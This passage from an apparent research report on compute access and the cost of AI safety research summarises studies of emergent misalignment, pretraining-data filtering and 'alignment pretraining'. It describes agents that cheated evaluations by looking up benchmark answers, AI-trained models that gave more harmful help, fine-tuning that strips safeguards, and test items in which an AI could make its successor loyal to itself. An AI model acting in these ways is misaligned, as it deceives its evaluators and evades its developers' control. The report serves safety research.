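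NSF also runs ACCESS, an older programme that shares out time on national supercomputers. Small requests for a first project get quick approval, and large ones go through competitive review. The programme's current funding ends in 2027. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-active universities accounted for about 71% of the national machines' users and about three quarters of the computing time. These figures predate NAIRR, so they do not show whether the newer programme reaches smaller institutions better. Researchers must still apply for free computing time, and Allen and Taufer point out that staff with heavy teaching loads and no administrative support have to write the proposals in their own time.

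The UK's AI Research Resource relies mainly on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with a GPU of the H100's generation. In a year it could supply up to 48 million GPU-hours, worth about $95 million at $2 an hour. The whole machine could do the computing for Olmo 3 in about ten days, but many projects share it. Switzerland has made a comparable investment for a much smaller population. A respondent told Khandelwal and colleagues that a national initiative would soon give Swiss universities 1,000 H100s, but they checked and found the number was 10,000.

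The European Union has a network of "AI factories" built around public supercomputers, and plans much larger "gigafactories". Woodward and Rogoyski describe four or five gigafactories with about 100,000 processors each. In November 2026 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of seven, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026). If each processor matched an H100, one gigafactory could supply the 350 million H100-hours for a run like Grok 4's in about five months. No European public programme has had that much computing power. However, the EU will have to import the chips, and industrial electricity costs about twice as much in Europe as in the United States.

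### The supply of open-weight models

A laboratory that adapts models depends on others to keep releasing good base models. In the papers Hao and colleagues collected, the most common family was Meta's Llama. By 2026 Chinese companies had taken the lead, and Qwen, GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi were the base or teacher models for most of the agents whose training costs are public. The main American exception is Nvidia's Nemotron, which Gnani used to build Evon.

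The largest recent open-weight release is Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a joint British and American government test in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. So a group that builds on the best open weights still starts well behind the leading models on at least one kind of long agent task.

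Licences determine what a group may do with the weights. The AI Index sorts open-weight releases into three types: unrestricted, restricted use and noncommercial, of which unrestricted was the most common in 2025. Conditions mostly concern large businesses. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5, for example, permits almost any use but requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. A university laboratory would never reach either threshold. It is more likely to run into terms attached to training data, as Engineering Group did with Nvidia's collection.

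Governments on both sides could interrupt the supply. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft exempts already public technology and simplifies licensing for open-source releases. The controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or programming interface. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

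Under this draft, a laboratory could keep using the models it had already downloaded. New releases would need the Chinese government's permission, which it could refuse even under a simplified procedure. The draft would affect groups that need model weights more than it would affect those that only buy tokens.

In July 2026 there were also reports that the US government was considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the lobbying that followed, in which Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint defence of open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington. They advise countries that depend on such models to keep lawful copies of the weights and enough hardware to run them. The same advice applies to laboratories, although few universities could run a model as large as Kimi K3.

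Groups that build scaffolds around closed models risk losing access to them suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used one returned on 1 July. Anyone running an experiment on that model lost nearly three weeks and had no copy to run themselves.

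If new open-weight releases stopped, a government could afford to replace a recent base model, but a university could not. At $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining would cost about $8 million for Kimi K2.5 and about $16 million for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not including the research needed to do it well. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model. However, it would have to do so again every year or two.

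### Does concentrated computing narrow research?

Besiroglu and colleagues think that when only companies can train large models, outsiders study whatever the companies choose to release, and companies have little reason to fund research that makes their products look worse. As evidence, they counted NeurIPS papers that used or studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The number rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. They also compared 25 fields of machine learning and found that the share of papers by academic-only teams fell more in fields where abstracts mentioned computing more often. This is a correlation between word counts and authorship, so other changes in those fields could explain part of it.

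Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of how a lack of outside scrutiny can delay the correction of a mistaken belief. OpenAI's CLIP, a 2021 model that links images to text, performed so well that many researchers credited its training objective. Controlled experiments about two to three years later showed that the objective mattered less than those researchers had thought. Laboratories that could have checked this earlier tended to avoid experiments that required pretraining.

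Developers also disclose less than they used to. In the AI Index count for 2025, they withheld the training code of 80 out of 95 notable models and released it as open source for four. More chips at universities would not fix this, because a laboratory can't repeat a training run without knowing how it was done.

The opposing view is that a few GPUs and a downloaded model are enough for most research that matters. Chen and colleagues offer the best data for it. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84–90% of all reported GPU capability but only 27–32% of citations. Of these papers, 14.5% were among the most cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the rest, yet most highly cited papers came from outside the group. After adjusting for topic, year and conference, hardware ten times as powerful was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage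 points in a paper's citation rank.

These figures show that researchers with modest hardware can do influential work. They don't show how much work a lack of hardware prevents, because an experiment that nobody could afford produces no paper and no citations. The measure of hardware is also rough. It counts chips but not how long they ran, so a student who used eight A100s for a day is counted the same as a team that used them for six months. Also, only 38.5% of the papers reported both the type and number of GPUs.

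The two views conflict less when we group research questions by the access they require. For a few thousand dollars, outsiders can study how to fine-tune a model, build a scaffold or compare agents, as long as developers keep releasing open weights. Studying what pretraining does to a model takes a budget closer to Ai2's, unless a small model is enough. No academic budget buys access to a closed model's internal records.

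### RSI Arena

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how much extra computing helps in the middle of this range. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. In the experiment, ten AI agents post-trained the same base model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, with no human choosing the data or writing the code. The base model has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. Each agent ran on a different commercial or open-weight model, such as GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Kimi K3.

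For six days in the autumn of 2026, the agents shared a cluster of 64 GPUs. Each could use up to 1,000 GPU-hours and spend up to $300 on calls to language models. Working conditions resembled those in a university. Several agents spent hours on memory errors or ran out of storage, and one waited almost 31 hours for eight GPUs.

Huang and colleagues judged the results in two ways. They ran 20 benchmarks and calculated how much of the gap each new model had closed between the base and Nvidia's own post-trained version. They also let people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one, then converted the votes into ratings. For two answers of similar length and formatting, the ratings predict the vote:

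**chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))**

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the votes.

All ten agents produced working assistants. The best, trained by GPT-6 Astra, closed 76% of the gap on the median benchmark. Nvidia's version had a higher raw rating, but the two were about level (1,095 for GPT-6 Astra's assistant and 1,094 for Nvidia's) after an adjustment for answer length and formatting, which influence voters. GPT-6 Astra used 761 GPU-hours and $288 of calls, or about $1,800 at $2 per GPU-hour. According to its own report, training the final model took 8.7 of those GPU-hours, and nearly all the rest went on experiments, tests and rejected versions.

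Models whose agents used more GPU-hours did not tend to get higher ratings. The rank correlation between GPU-hours and rating was −0.21, on a scale where +1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order and 0 means no relation. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 19 GPU-hours because its model had passed almost all of its own tests. People rated that model above two others whose agents had each used about 1,000 GPU-hours.

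This result is only weak evidence that computing does not matter. Huang and colleagues note that with ten agents, a correlation has to be above about 0.65 or below about −0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.75 to +0.5, so more computing hours could still have a fairly strong benefit.

Single agents also have a large effect on the correlation. Recalculated from the published table, it is +0.05 without DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and +0.38 without both DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3. These two agents used the most GPU time, and the models they trained lost votes partly because of how they answered. DeepSeek's model often gave very short answers, and Muse's sometimes used up its whole allowance on hidden reasoning.

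A second stage gave each agent the votes on its own model, three more days and another 500 GPU-hours. The DeepSeek agent trained its model to write longer answers, and the model gained 172 points relative to Nvidia's. Across all ten agents, the correlation between hours used in this stage and gain in rating was +0.54, based on the published figures, which is also too small to rule out chance. The correlation may partly reflect that the lowest-rated models had the most room to improve and their agents happened to use many hours.

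A more basic limit is that the agents chose how many hours to use and differed in skill, so a good agent that stopped early could make extra hours look less useful than they are. A fairer test would run the same agent many times with different budgets. No agent had more than 1,000 GPU-hours in the first stage, so the experiment can't show what spending $100,000 or $1 million would add. It also produced chat assistants, and none of its benchmarks required using tools over many steps.

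RSI Arena is better evidence that skilled labour is becoming less of an obstacle. All ten agents completed a job that usually needs experienced engineers, each for no more than $300 in model fees. The work still needed checking. The instructions did not mention safety, and three of the ten models they produced gave more harmful help than the base model on StrongREJECT, a test of responses to dangerous requests. Several of the agents' descriptions of their models also contained errors, such as the wrong type of GPU.

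Huang and colleagues put the cost of the whole study at about $47,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford. A study large enough to settle the question about GPU-hours would be harder to pay for. It would need about 190 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, and at the average use in the first stage these would cost about $280,000.

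## What does a safety evaluation cost, and who can repeat it?

A safety evaluation tests whether a finished model has a dangerous ability or tendency, such as the ability to break into a computer network or a tendency to exceed limits its user has set. To repeat one, an outside group runs the same test on the same model, without training anything. Repeating a training experiment, in which researchers change how a model learns and study the effect, usually costs more.

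Repeating an evaluation of an agent can cost anywhere from about a dollar to tens of thousands of dollars. An agent that gets less computing time often scores lower, so a cheap test can miss a dangerous ability.

### Working out the bill

Most of the cost of testing an agent follows from one multiplication:

**cost = tasks × repeats × tokens per rollout × price per token + grading + sandboxes + human baselines**

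Human baselines are attempts by skilled people at the same tasks, and they show how hard those tasks are. Providers charge less for tokens the model reads (input) than for tokens it writes (output), so a cost estimate needs a price for each.

Srivastava (2026), in *CFAgentBench*, publishes enough detail to work through an example. The benchmark tests whether agents can do the work of a construction company's finance department, such as coding invoices and checking payrolls, in simulated versions of the usual software. Srivastava ran 40 tasks five times each, which makes 200 rollouts. DeepSeek-V3.1 read 9.9 million tokens in total and wrote 0.3 million, or 49,500 and 1,500 per rollout. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the list prices for Claude Opus 4.8, the same volume would cost:

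**40 × 5 × (49,500 × $5 + 1,500 × $25) ÷ 1,000,000 = $57**

The three open-weight models that Srivastava tested cost $2.98, $1.38 and $0.78. All three cost about 30 cents per million tokens, so nearly all the difference comes from how much text each model used, which ranged from 51,000 tokens per rollout down to 13,000. Token use also makes the $57 uncertain, because Opus might take more or fewer steps than DeepSeek did and hidden reasoning would add output tokens. Discounts for text the provider has recently processed would lower the bill.

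The tester pays for every token the agent reads and writes, whether the agent handles construction finance or attacks a simulated network. CFAgentBench focuses on construction finance, but it includes a simple safety test. In some tasks the agent must prepare a payment and then stop for human approval, and it fails if it tries to make the payment itself, even if the payment is correct.

But the benchmark is at the cheap end of the range because its tasks are short, a program grades them, and the simulated software runs on an ordinary computer.

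Running each task several times is worth the extra cost. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 67% of its attempts, but it succeeded all five times on only 38% of the tasks. An agent that respected a spending limit in four runs out of five would probably look safe to someone who ran the test once. Adding tasks also helps, because with 40 tasks the overall score is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. Srivastava plans a public test of 569 tasks, which would reduce the uncertainty to about 4 points. At the same token use per task, it would cost about $810 on Opus, 14 times as much as the 40-task test.

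### Longer tasks and harder grading

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a single task that lasts three simulated months. The agent receives real news articles day by day and updates its forecasts on 330 questions. GPT 5.5 took about 3,700 turns. One run cost about $50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus. Grading each run cost up to another $50, because a second model had to check more than 10,000 free-form answers against the truth. Goel and colleagues ran every agent three times, so the total for DeepSeek was between $150 and $300.

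The researchers could not afford to pay by the token for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so they used the companies' subscription plans for programmers, at roughly $220 a month each. They guess that paying by the token might have cost ten times as much. A group that wants to repeat the work therefore depends on the companies continuing to sell such plans.

Grading an agent can cost more than running it. Hu and colleagues tested computer-use agents and had a language model judge each attempt from its screenshots, tool calls and terminal output. For one run of the 184 MyPCBench tasks, judging cost about $120, and having GPT 5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 attempt the tasks cost about $260. Over the whole study, judging cost $8,640, a partly estimated figure, compared with about $2,850 in fees for the commercial agents. The group also ran agents on its own chips, which took 8,170 GPU-hours, worth about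 $16,300 at $2 an hour. Ten people checked the failed attempts by hand and were paid $100 each per batch.

A cheaper judge might have given a very different result. MyPCBench's official score for GPT 5.5 is 45.1%, from a judge that relied on screenshots. Agents that work through the command line leave few screenshots. Hu and colleagues used a fuller record and measured 85%, though they allowed three attempts per task.

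In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) give the largest public account of evaluation costs. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Running the tasks one after another could have taken weeks, so they built software that spreads them over hundreds of rented virtual machines and finishes in hours.

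Evaluating a typical agent costs far less than the total suggests. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the median at roughly $800 for one agent on the leaderboard's main benchmarks. But a single task from SWE-bench Verified cost anywhere from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and scaffold. Spending more did not always give a better score. On one web-browsing benchmark, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

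The $40,000 mostly paid for one run of each combination. Eight runs of each would cost about $320,000, by Hugging Face's estimate.

Human baselines are expensive to collect, but other groups can reuse them once they are published. For RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks, the testing organisation METR collected 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has assumed in other work, the experts' time would cost up to $85,000. One pass by an agent uses $140 to $840 of chip time. Somebody has to pay for new baselines whenever models become too capable for the existing tasks.

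### What METR and the UK government's testers spend

METR, an American nonprofit, is best known for measuring time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model is likely to succeed at it half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure but gives no costs. Staff first choose a scaffold and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks. They then run every test task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs, and check the results for cheating and for runs that had too few tokens. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

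At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price, 1,000 rollouts would cost about $1,800. Two weeks of one person's time would cost $12,800 at $160 an hour, the rate used earlier for staff at leading companies. These figures are rough, but labour probably makes up most of METR's costs.

Some of METR's tests cost much more. In one, agents had to speed up a program that people had already heavily optimised, and METR let each of six models spend up to $10,000 per run, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. One run of each model could therefore have cost $60,000 in total.

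*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the cost of individual runs in tests of hacking ability, where each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens. The average run cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. Irregular, a security company that took part, paid from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. At Opus 4.8's list price, reading 50 million tokens would cost $250, so the average was probably low because some runs ended early and repeated text was discounted.

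AISI's main set of short hacking tasks has 71 tasks, and AISI normally runs each one five times. At $10 a run, testing one model costs about $3,600.

The table lists these costs from lowest to highest. The AISI figure is an estimate, and staff costs are extra throughout.

| Evaluation | What the cost covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CFAgentBench, open-weight model | 40 tasks, five times | $1–3 |
| CFAgentBench, Claude Opus 4.8 | The same, at list prices | $57 |
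| FutureSim, DeepSeek V4 Pro | One three-month simulation, with grading | $50–100 |
| MyPCBench, GPT 5.5 | 184 tasks once, with grading | $380 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, typical agent | Its main benchmarks, once | $800 |
| AISI hacking tasks | 71 tasks, five times | $3,600 |
| PaperBench (repeating AI research papers) | 20 papers once, with grading | $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, complete | Nine models on nine benchmarks | $40,000 |

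A doctoral student with $1,000 could therefore repeat most single-agent tests once, and a university laboratory could repeat any one of them several times. Few academic groups could test every new model this way.

### A small budget produces a low score

Every evaluation limits how long an agent may work, usually by capping its tokens or steps. The cap hardly mattered for older models, because they got stuck early. AISI and Irregular found that models released since November 2025 keep making progress with 10 to 50 times the usual cap. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

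The success rate in these tests rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled. Each further gain of that size therefore costs twice as much as the one before, and wherever an evaluator stops, a larger budget would almost always have produced a higher reported success rate.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much the token budget affects the result. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best recent models had an estimated 80% time horizon of about two hours on hacking tasks, meaning that they succeed four times out of five on tasks of that length. With 50 million tokens, the estimate was about 14 hours. The larger budget also made the upward trend in time horizons over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. A tester who could afford only the smaller budget would have underestimated both the models' hacking ability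 and how fast it was growing.

A cap on tokens hurts performance most on longer tasks. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

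If this pattern holds, testing will become much more expensive as models improve. A billion tokens cost $500 at 50 cents per million and $5,000 at $5 per million. If each attempt at a week-long task used at least a billion tokens, testing one model on ten such tasks, with five attempts at each, would cost at least $25,000 at the lower price and $250,000 at the higher one.

AISI's hacking tasks are private, but its researchers have found similar effects on public benchmarks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, at least ten times the usual budget. When the conversation grew too long, the model summarised it and continued. The model could submit up to 999 answers.

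Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets on three of the five benchmarks: FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, every model levelled off within its usual budget. According to AISI, this is because extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Hacking allows this kind of checking, since an attacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked.

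In half of the attempts, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again. That is realistic for breaking into a computer but not for giving medical advice, so a high score under these rules does not always predict what a model would do in use. The study comprised nearly 24,000 attempts. If all of them had used their full token allowance, they would have taken about 330 billion tokens, which would cost about $164,000 even at 50 cents per million.

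Other studies show that spending more does not always help. Kapoor and colleagues found that asking a model to reason more at each step lowered its accuracy in most of their comparisons. In FutureSim, GPT 5.5 forecast better as its reasoning setting rose, but the highest setting brought no further gain. Kapoor and colleagues tested older models, mostly with a single run each, and reasoning longer at each step is different from being allowed more steps. Their result therefore does not contradict AISI's, but evaluators have to measure the effect of a larger budget rather than assume it.

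### Which budget is the right one?

When the philosopher Toby Ord asked METR for its cost data, it explained that it aims to measure the best performance a model can reach, whatever the cost. In practice, it raises the token limit until the score stops improving. But this method gives no definite answer if the score never levels off (METR, 2026).

AISI capped its earlier tests at 2.5 million tokens partly because, without the cap, recent models solved too many of the tasks for AISI to calculate a time horizon. However, the cap also meant that the tests understated what the models could do.

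Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, a success costs $50. This helps in judging a threat because it indicates what an attacker would have to pay. The cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to hopeless attempts.

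The number of attempts matters in the same way as their length. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, a single attempt will probably miss the ability, while 50 attempts have a 92% chance of revealing it. At the usual 95% confidence level, five failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate as high as 45%, and a tester needs 59 failures in a row to rule out a rate above 5%. At $10 a run, 59 attempts at each of AISI's 71 tasks would cost about $42,000.

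A small budget is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, because one clear success is good evidence. A company that wants to call its model safe needs to show that the model probably lacks the ability, which takes many long attempts.

The known shortcuts help little with safety evaluations. Ndzomga found that evaluators could drop 44% to 70% of a benchmark's tasks by keeping only those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. The shorter tests still ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly, even when the agents used unfamiliar scaffolds, but they predicted the actual scores much less accurately. Safety decisions usually depend on whether a model passes a fixed threshold, not on which of two models is better. The shortcut also drops the hardest tasks, where a new ability would first appear.

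Sharing logs saves more money, because other researchers can grade the same rollouts again without paying for new ones. Kapoor and colleagues published the logs of all their rollouts. When they read the logs, they found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. Publishing the logs of a successful hacking test is riskier, because people could use them as instructions.

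### Barriers that money does not remove

An outsider who tests a closed model sends text to the company's servers and gets text back, so they cannot examine the model's internal workings. They also cannot check which model answered, which makes it difficult to repeat a test exactly. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the weights behind a model's name without notice. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, could by default supply versions of a model stored at different levels of precision. OpenAI also removed an option from its interface, which broke several of the group's scaffolds.

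Companies also withdraw model versions or never release them. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview for testing, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Another group could repeat that result only if Anthropic gave it the same version.

Many of the best tests are also private, to keep the answers out of later models' training data. Srivastava holds back 303 of CFAgentBench's 1,014 planned tasks and intends to score them remotely, so that outsiders can submit an agent without seeing the answers. METR keeps many of its tasks private and will run an open-weight model only through a provider that stores none of the data. AISI and Irregular keep their hacking tasks private too. Outsiders therefore have to trust the results or build similar tests themselves.

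Terms of use are a further obstacle because they commonly forbid users to seek harmful output or get around a model's safeguards, which some safety tests have to do. A company can suspend the account of a researcher who tries. Even where testing is allowed, the public version of a model may refuse a hacking task that the underlying model could complete, so the score reflects the refusal and is weak evidence of the model's ability.

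Open weights remove most of these problems, since anyone can keep a copy and run the same test years later. But fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so testing a base model does not show whether the many versions others make from it are safe. The fine-tuning job in the first section cost $25, while a typical agent's run through the Holistic Agent Leaderboard costs about $800. At those prices, testing each version would cost far more than making it.

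### Evaluators inside the companies

For closed models, the main alternative to public testing is for the company to give selected outsiders access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

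OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four embedded assessors, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Anthropic's arrangement seems to give its evaluators more freedom, because people with an employee's access can follow up problems that nobody expected at the start. OpenAI's brings in more organisations with different specialities, such as Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a network. A request to delay a report is weaker than a veto, but a delayed report may appear only after the company has released the model.

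These arrangements let a second group check a company's claims, which is a large improvement on a company testing itself, but they do not let a third group check the second group's work. They also rely heavily on METR, which works with both companies and has limited capacity. In May 2026, METR's public list still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

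## Which safety experiments need a model trained from scratch?

A safety experiment needs a model trained from scratch when it tests how pretraining data affects a model. Most other experiments test how a later change affects a finished model. Fine-tuning is enough for those, because researchers can compare the changed model with the base model, which anyone can download. To test the effect of pretraining data, they must compare two models that learned from different text. No existing method reliably removes what a model has already learned, so somebody has to train both.

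A fine-tuning study can cost a few thousand dollars. A careful pretraining study costs several hundred thousand, even with small models.

### Questions that fine-tuning can answer

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) examined whether training an agent to make money also makes it less honest. Two language models play a buyer and a seller who haggle over goods such as a bag of rice. Each has a limit price that the other may not know. If the seller will accept no less than $1 and the buyer will pay no more than $2, they have the $1 difference to divide. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for the share of this difference it won. GPT-5.2 then rated the conversations for honesty, from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against the agent's own interest).

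Training the buyer lowered the price by about 45 cents in this example and cut the buyer's honesty rating by 0.35. Training the seller raised the price by 35 to 47 cents and cut the seller's rating by up to 0.72. In one version the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

Each training run took up to 192 GPU-hours, or $384 at $2 an hour. The whole project used about 3,000 GPU-hours ($6,000) and about $2,000 in fees for commercial models. The six main runs account for at most 1,152 of those hours, so most of the computing went to variations and discarded runs. To stay within their budget, Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained only one base model and turned off its step-by-step reasoning.

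Fine-tuning is also the right way to study how training a model on one narrow task can change its behavior on others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving hostile answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against the intentions of its developers or users.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how common the effect is. They used LoRA to fine-tune one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another copy on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 unfinished sentences. When the sentence was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, the secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code copy described a revenge killing. A judge model scored the answers, and the difference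 between the two copies' scores measured the effect. Because both copies were fine-tuned, this difference excludes the general damage that any fine-tuning can do.

The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested 12 open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, using two random seeds for each. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect with both seeds. Three more showed it with just one seed, which was the same for all three, so a group that had run a single seed would have counted either five affected models or two, depending on the seed.

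The saved checkpoints also showed that the models learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill.

Schreiber and Goldstein do not report what their training cost, but it must have been cheap. Assuming 500 tokens per example, one run covers 2.7 million tokens. Even at Tinker's price of $32 per million tokens for a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, one run would cost $86, and 48 would cost about $4,100. The obstacle to repeating the GPT-4o part is access rather than money, because OpenAI no longer accepts new users for its fine-tuning service.

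Other groups have tried to reproduce the basic finding, with mixed results. Tennant, Timm and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment and Realignment*, reproduced it in small open-weight models during one week of a training programme, using dangerous medical advice as well as code. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misaligned answers from all four models tested, at rates of 17% to 35%, after training on other narrow datasets. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models that found rates well under 1%. Differences in training data probably explain much of the disagreement, because bad advice seems to affect small models more readily than insecure code does. The studies also measure misalignment differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

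### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that never reads about a dangerous subject stays ignorant of it. The question matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune away safeguards added after pretraining.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. They trained one model on all of this text. For the others, a program searched each document for 6,178 terms linked to biological threats. The strictest version dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. A milder version passed those documents to a small classifier, which kept the ones it judged harmless. Even the most compute-intensive filter used less than 1% as much computation as training.

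On multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models scored 34% to 37%, where guessing gives 25%. A harder format hides the alternatives and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own. In that format, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered models scored 24% to 27%, about chance. Filtering hardly changed general ability.

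The filtered models also resisted tampering when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers for up to 10,000 steps. Attackers can usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. This attack took about 34 GPU-hours, or $68 at $2 an hour. The data may be an attacker's larger expense, since the dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost their makers more than $200,000. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information in its prompt, so giving an agent built on one a search tool could undo much of the protection.

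One complete training run took 15,632 GPU-hours, close to the 15,900 predicted by the formulas in the first section. At $2 an hour, that is about $31,000. The contract for all the pretraining cost $476,000, but at the same rate, training the released models would have cost only about $136,000. A higher hourly price, trial runs and unused time could explain the difference.

### Alignment Pretraining

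*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used the same design to study a model's tendencies instead of its knowledge. The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on this writing might learn to predict that an AI assistant will behave that way, and then behave that way itself.

They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of better text:

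- **Unfiltered:** the ordinary data.
- **Filtered:** the same data without most documents about AI, about 9% of the total, with other documents repeated to fill the gap.
- **Misalignment added:** the ordinary data and 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly.
- **Alignment added:** the ordinary data and 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents in which AI systems face similar temptations and behave well.

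The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned but useful to an AI with goals of its own. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers or to the current model. Tice and colleagues based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of the questions and held back the other 1,503.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last two rows show a cheaper variant, in which the finished unfiltered model got only 1 billion tokens of continued pretraining, half of them synthetic documents and half replayed text. The last column shows results on the same questions as the first, after all the models had the same post-training and with no description of the assistant's role in the prompt.

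| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 |
| Misalignment added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 |
| Alignment added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 |
| Alignment added, short variant | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 |
| Misalignment added, short variant | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and most of the benefit survived post-training. It lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

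The short variant reproduced this main result. Its effect was even larger than the full run's before post-training, and afterwards it was only two points worse. For the misaligned documents, the two approaches had opposite results. After post-training, the model trained on these documents throughout pretraining was less misaligned than the unfiltered model, while the model trained on them only at the end was more misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. A group that could afford only the short variant would have drawn the wrong conclusion about bad examples in pretraining data. It also could not have tested filtering, because its base model had already been trained on the text that filtering would remove.

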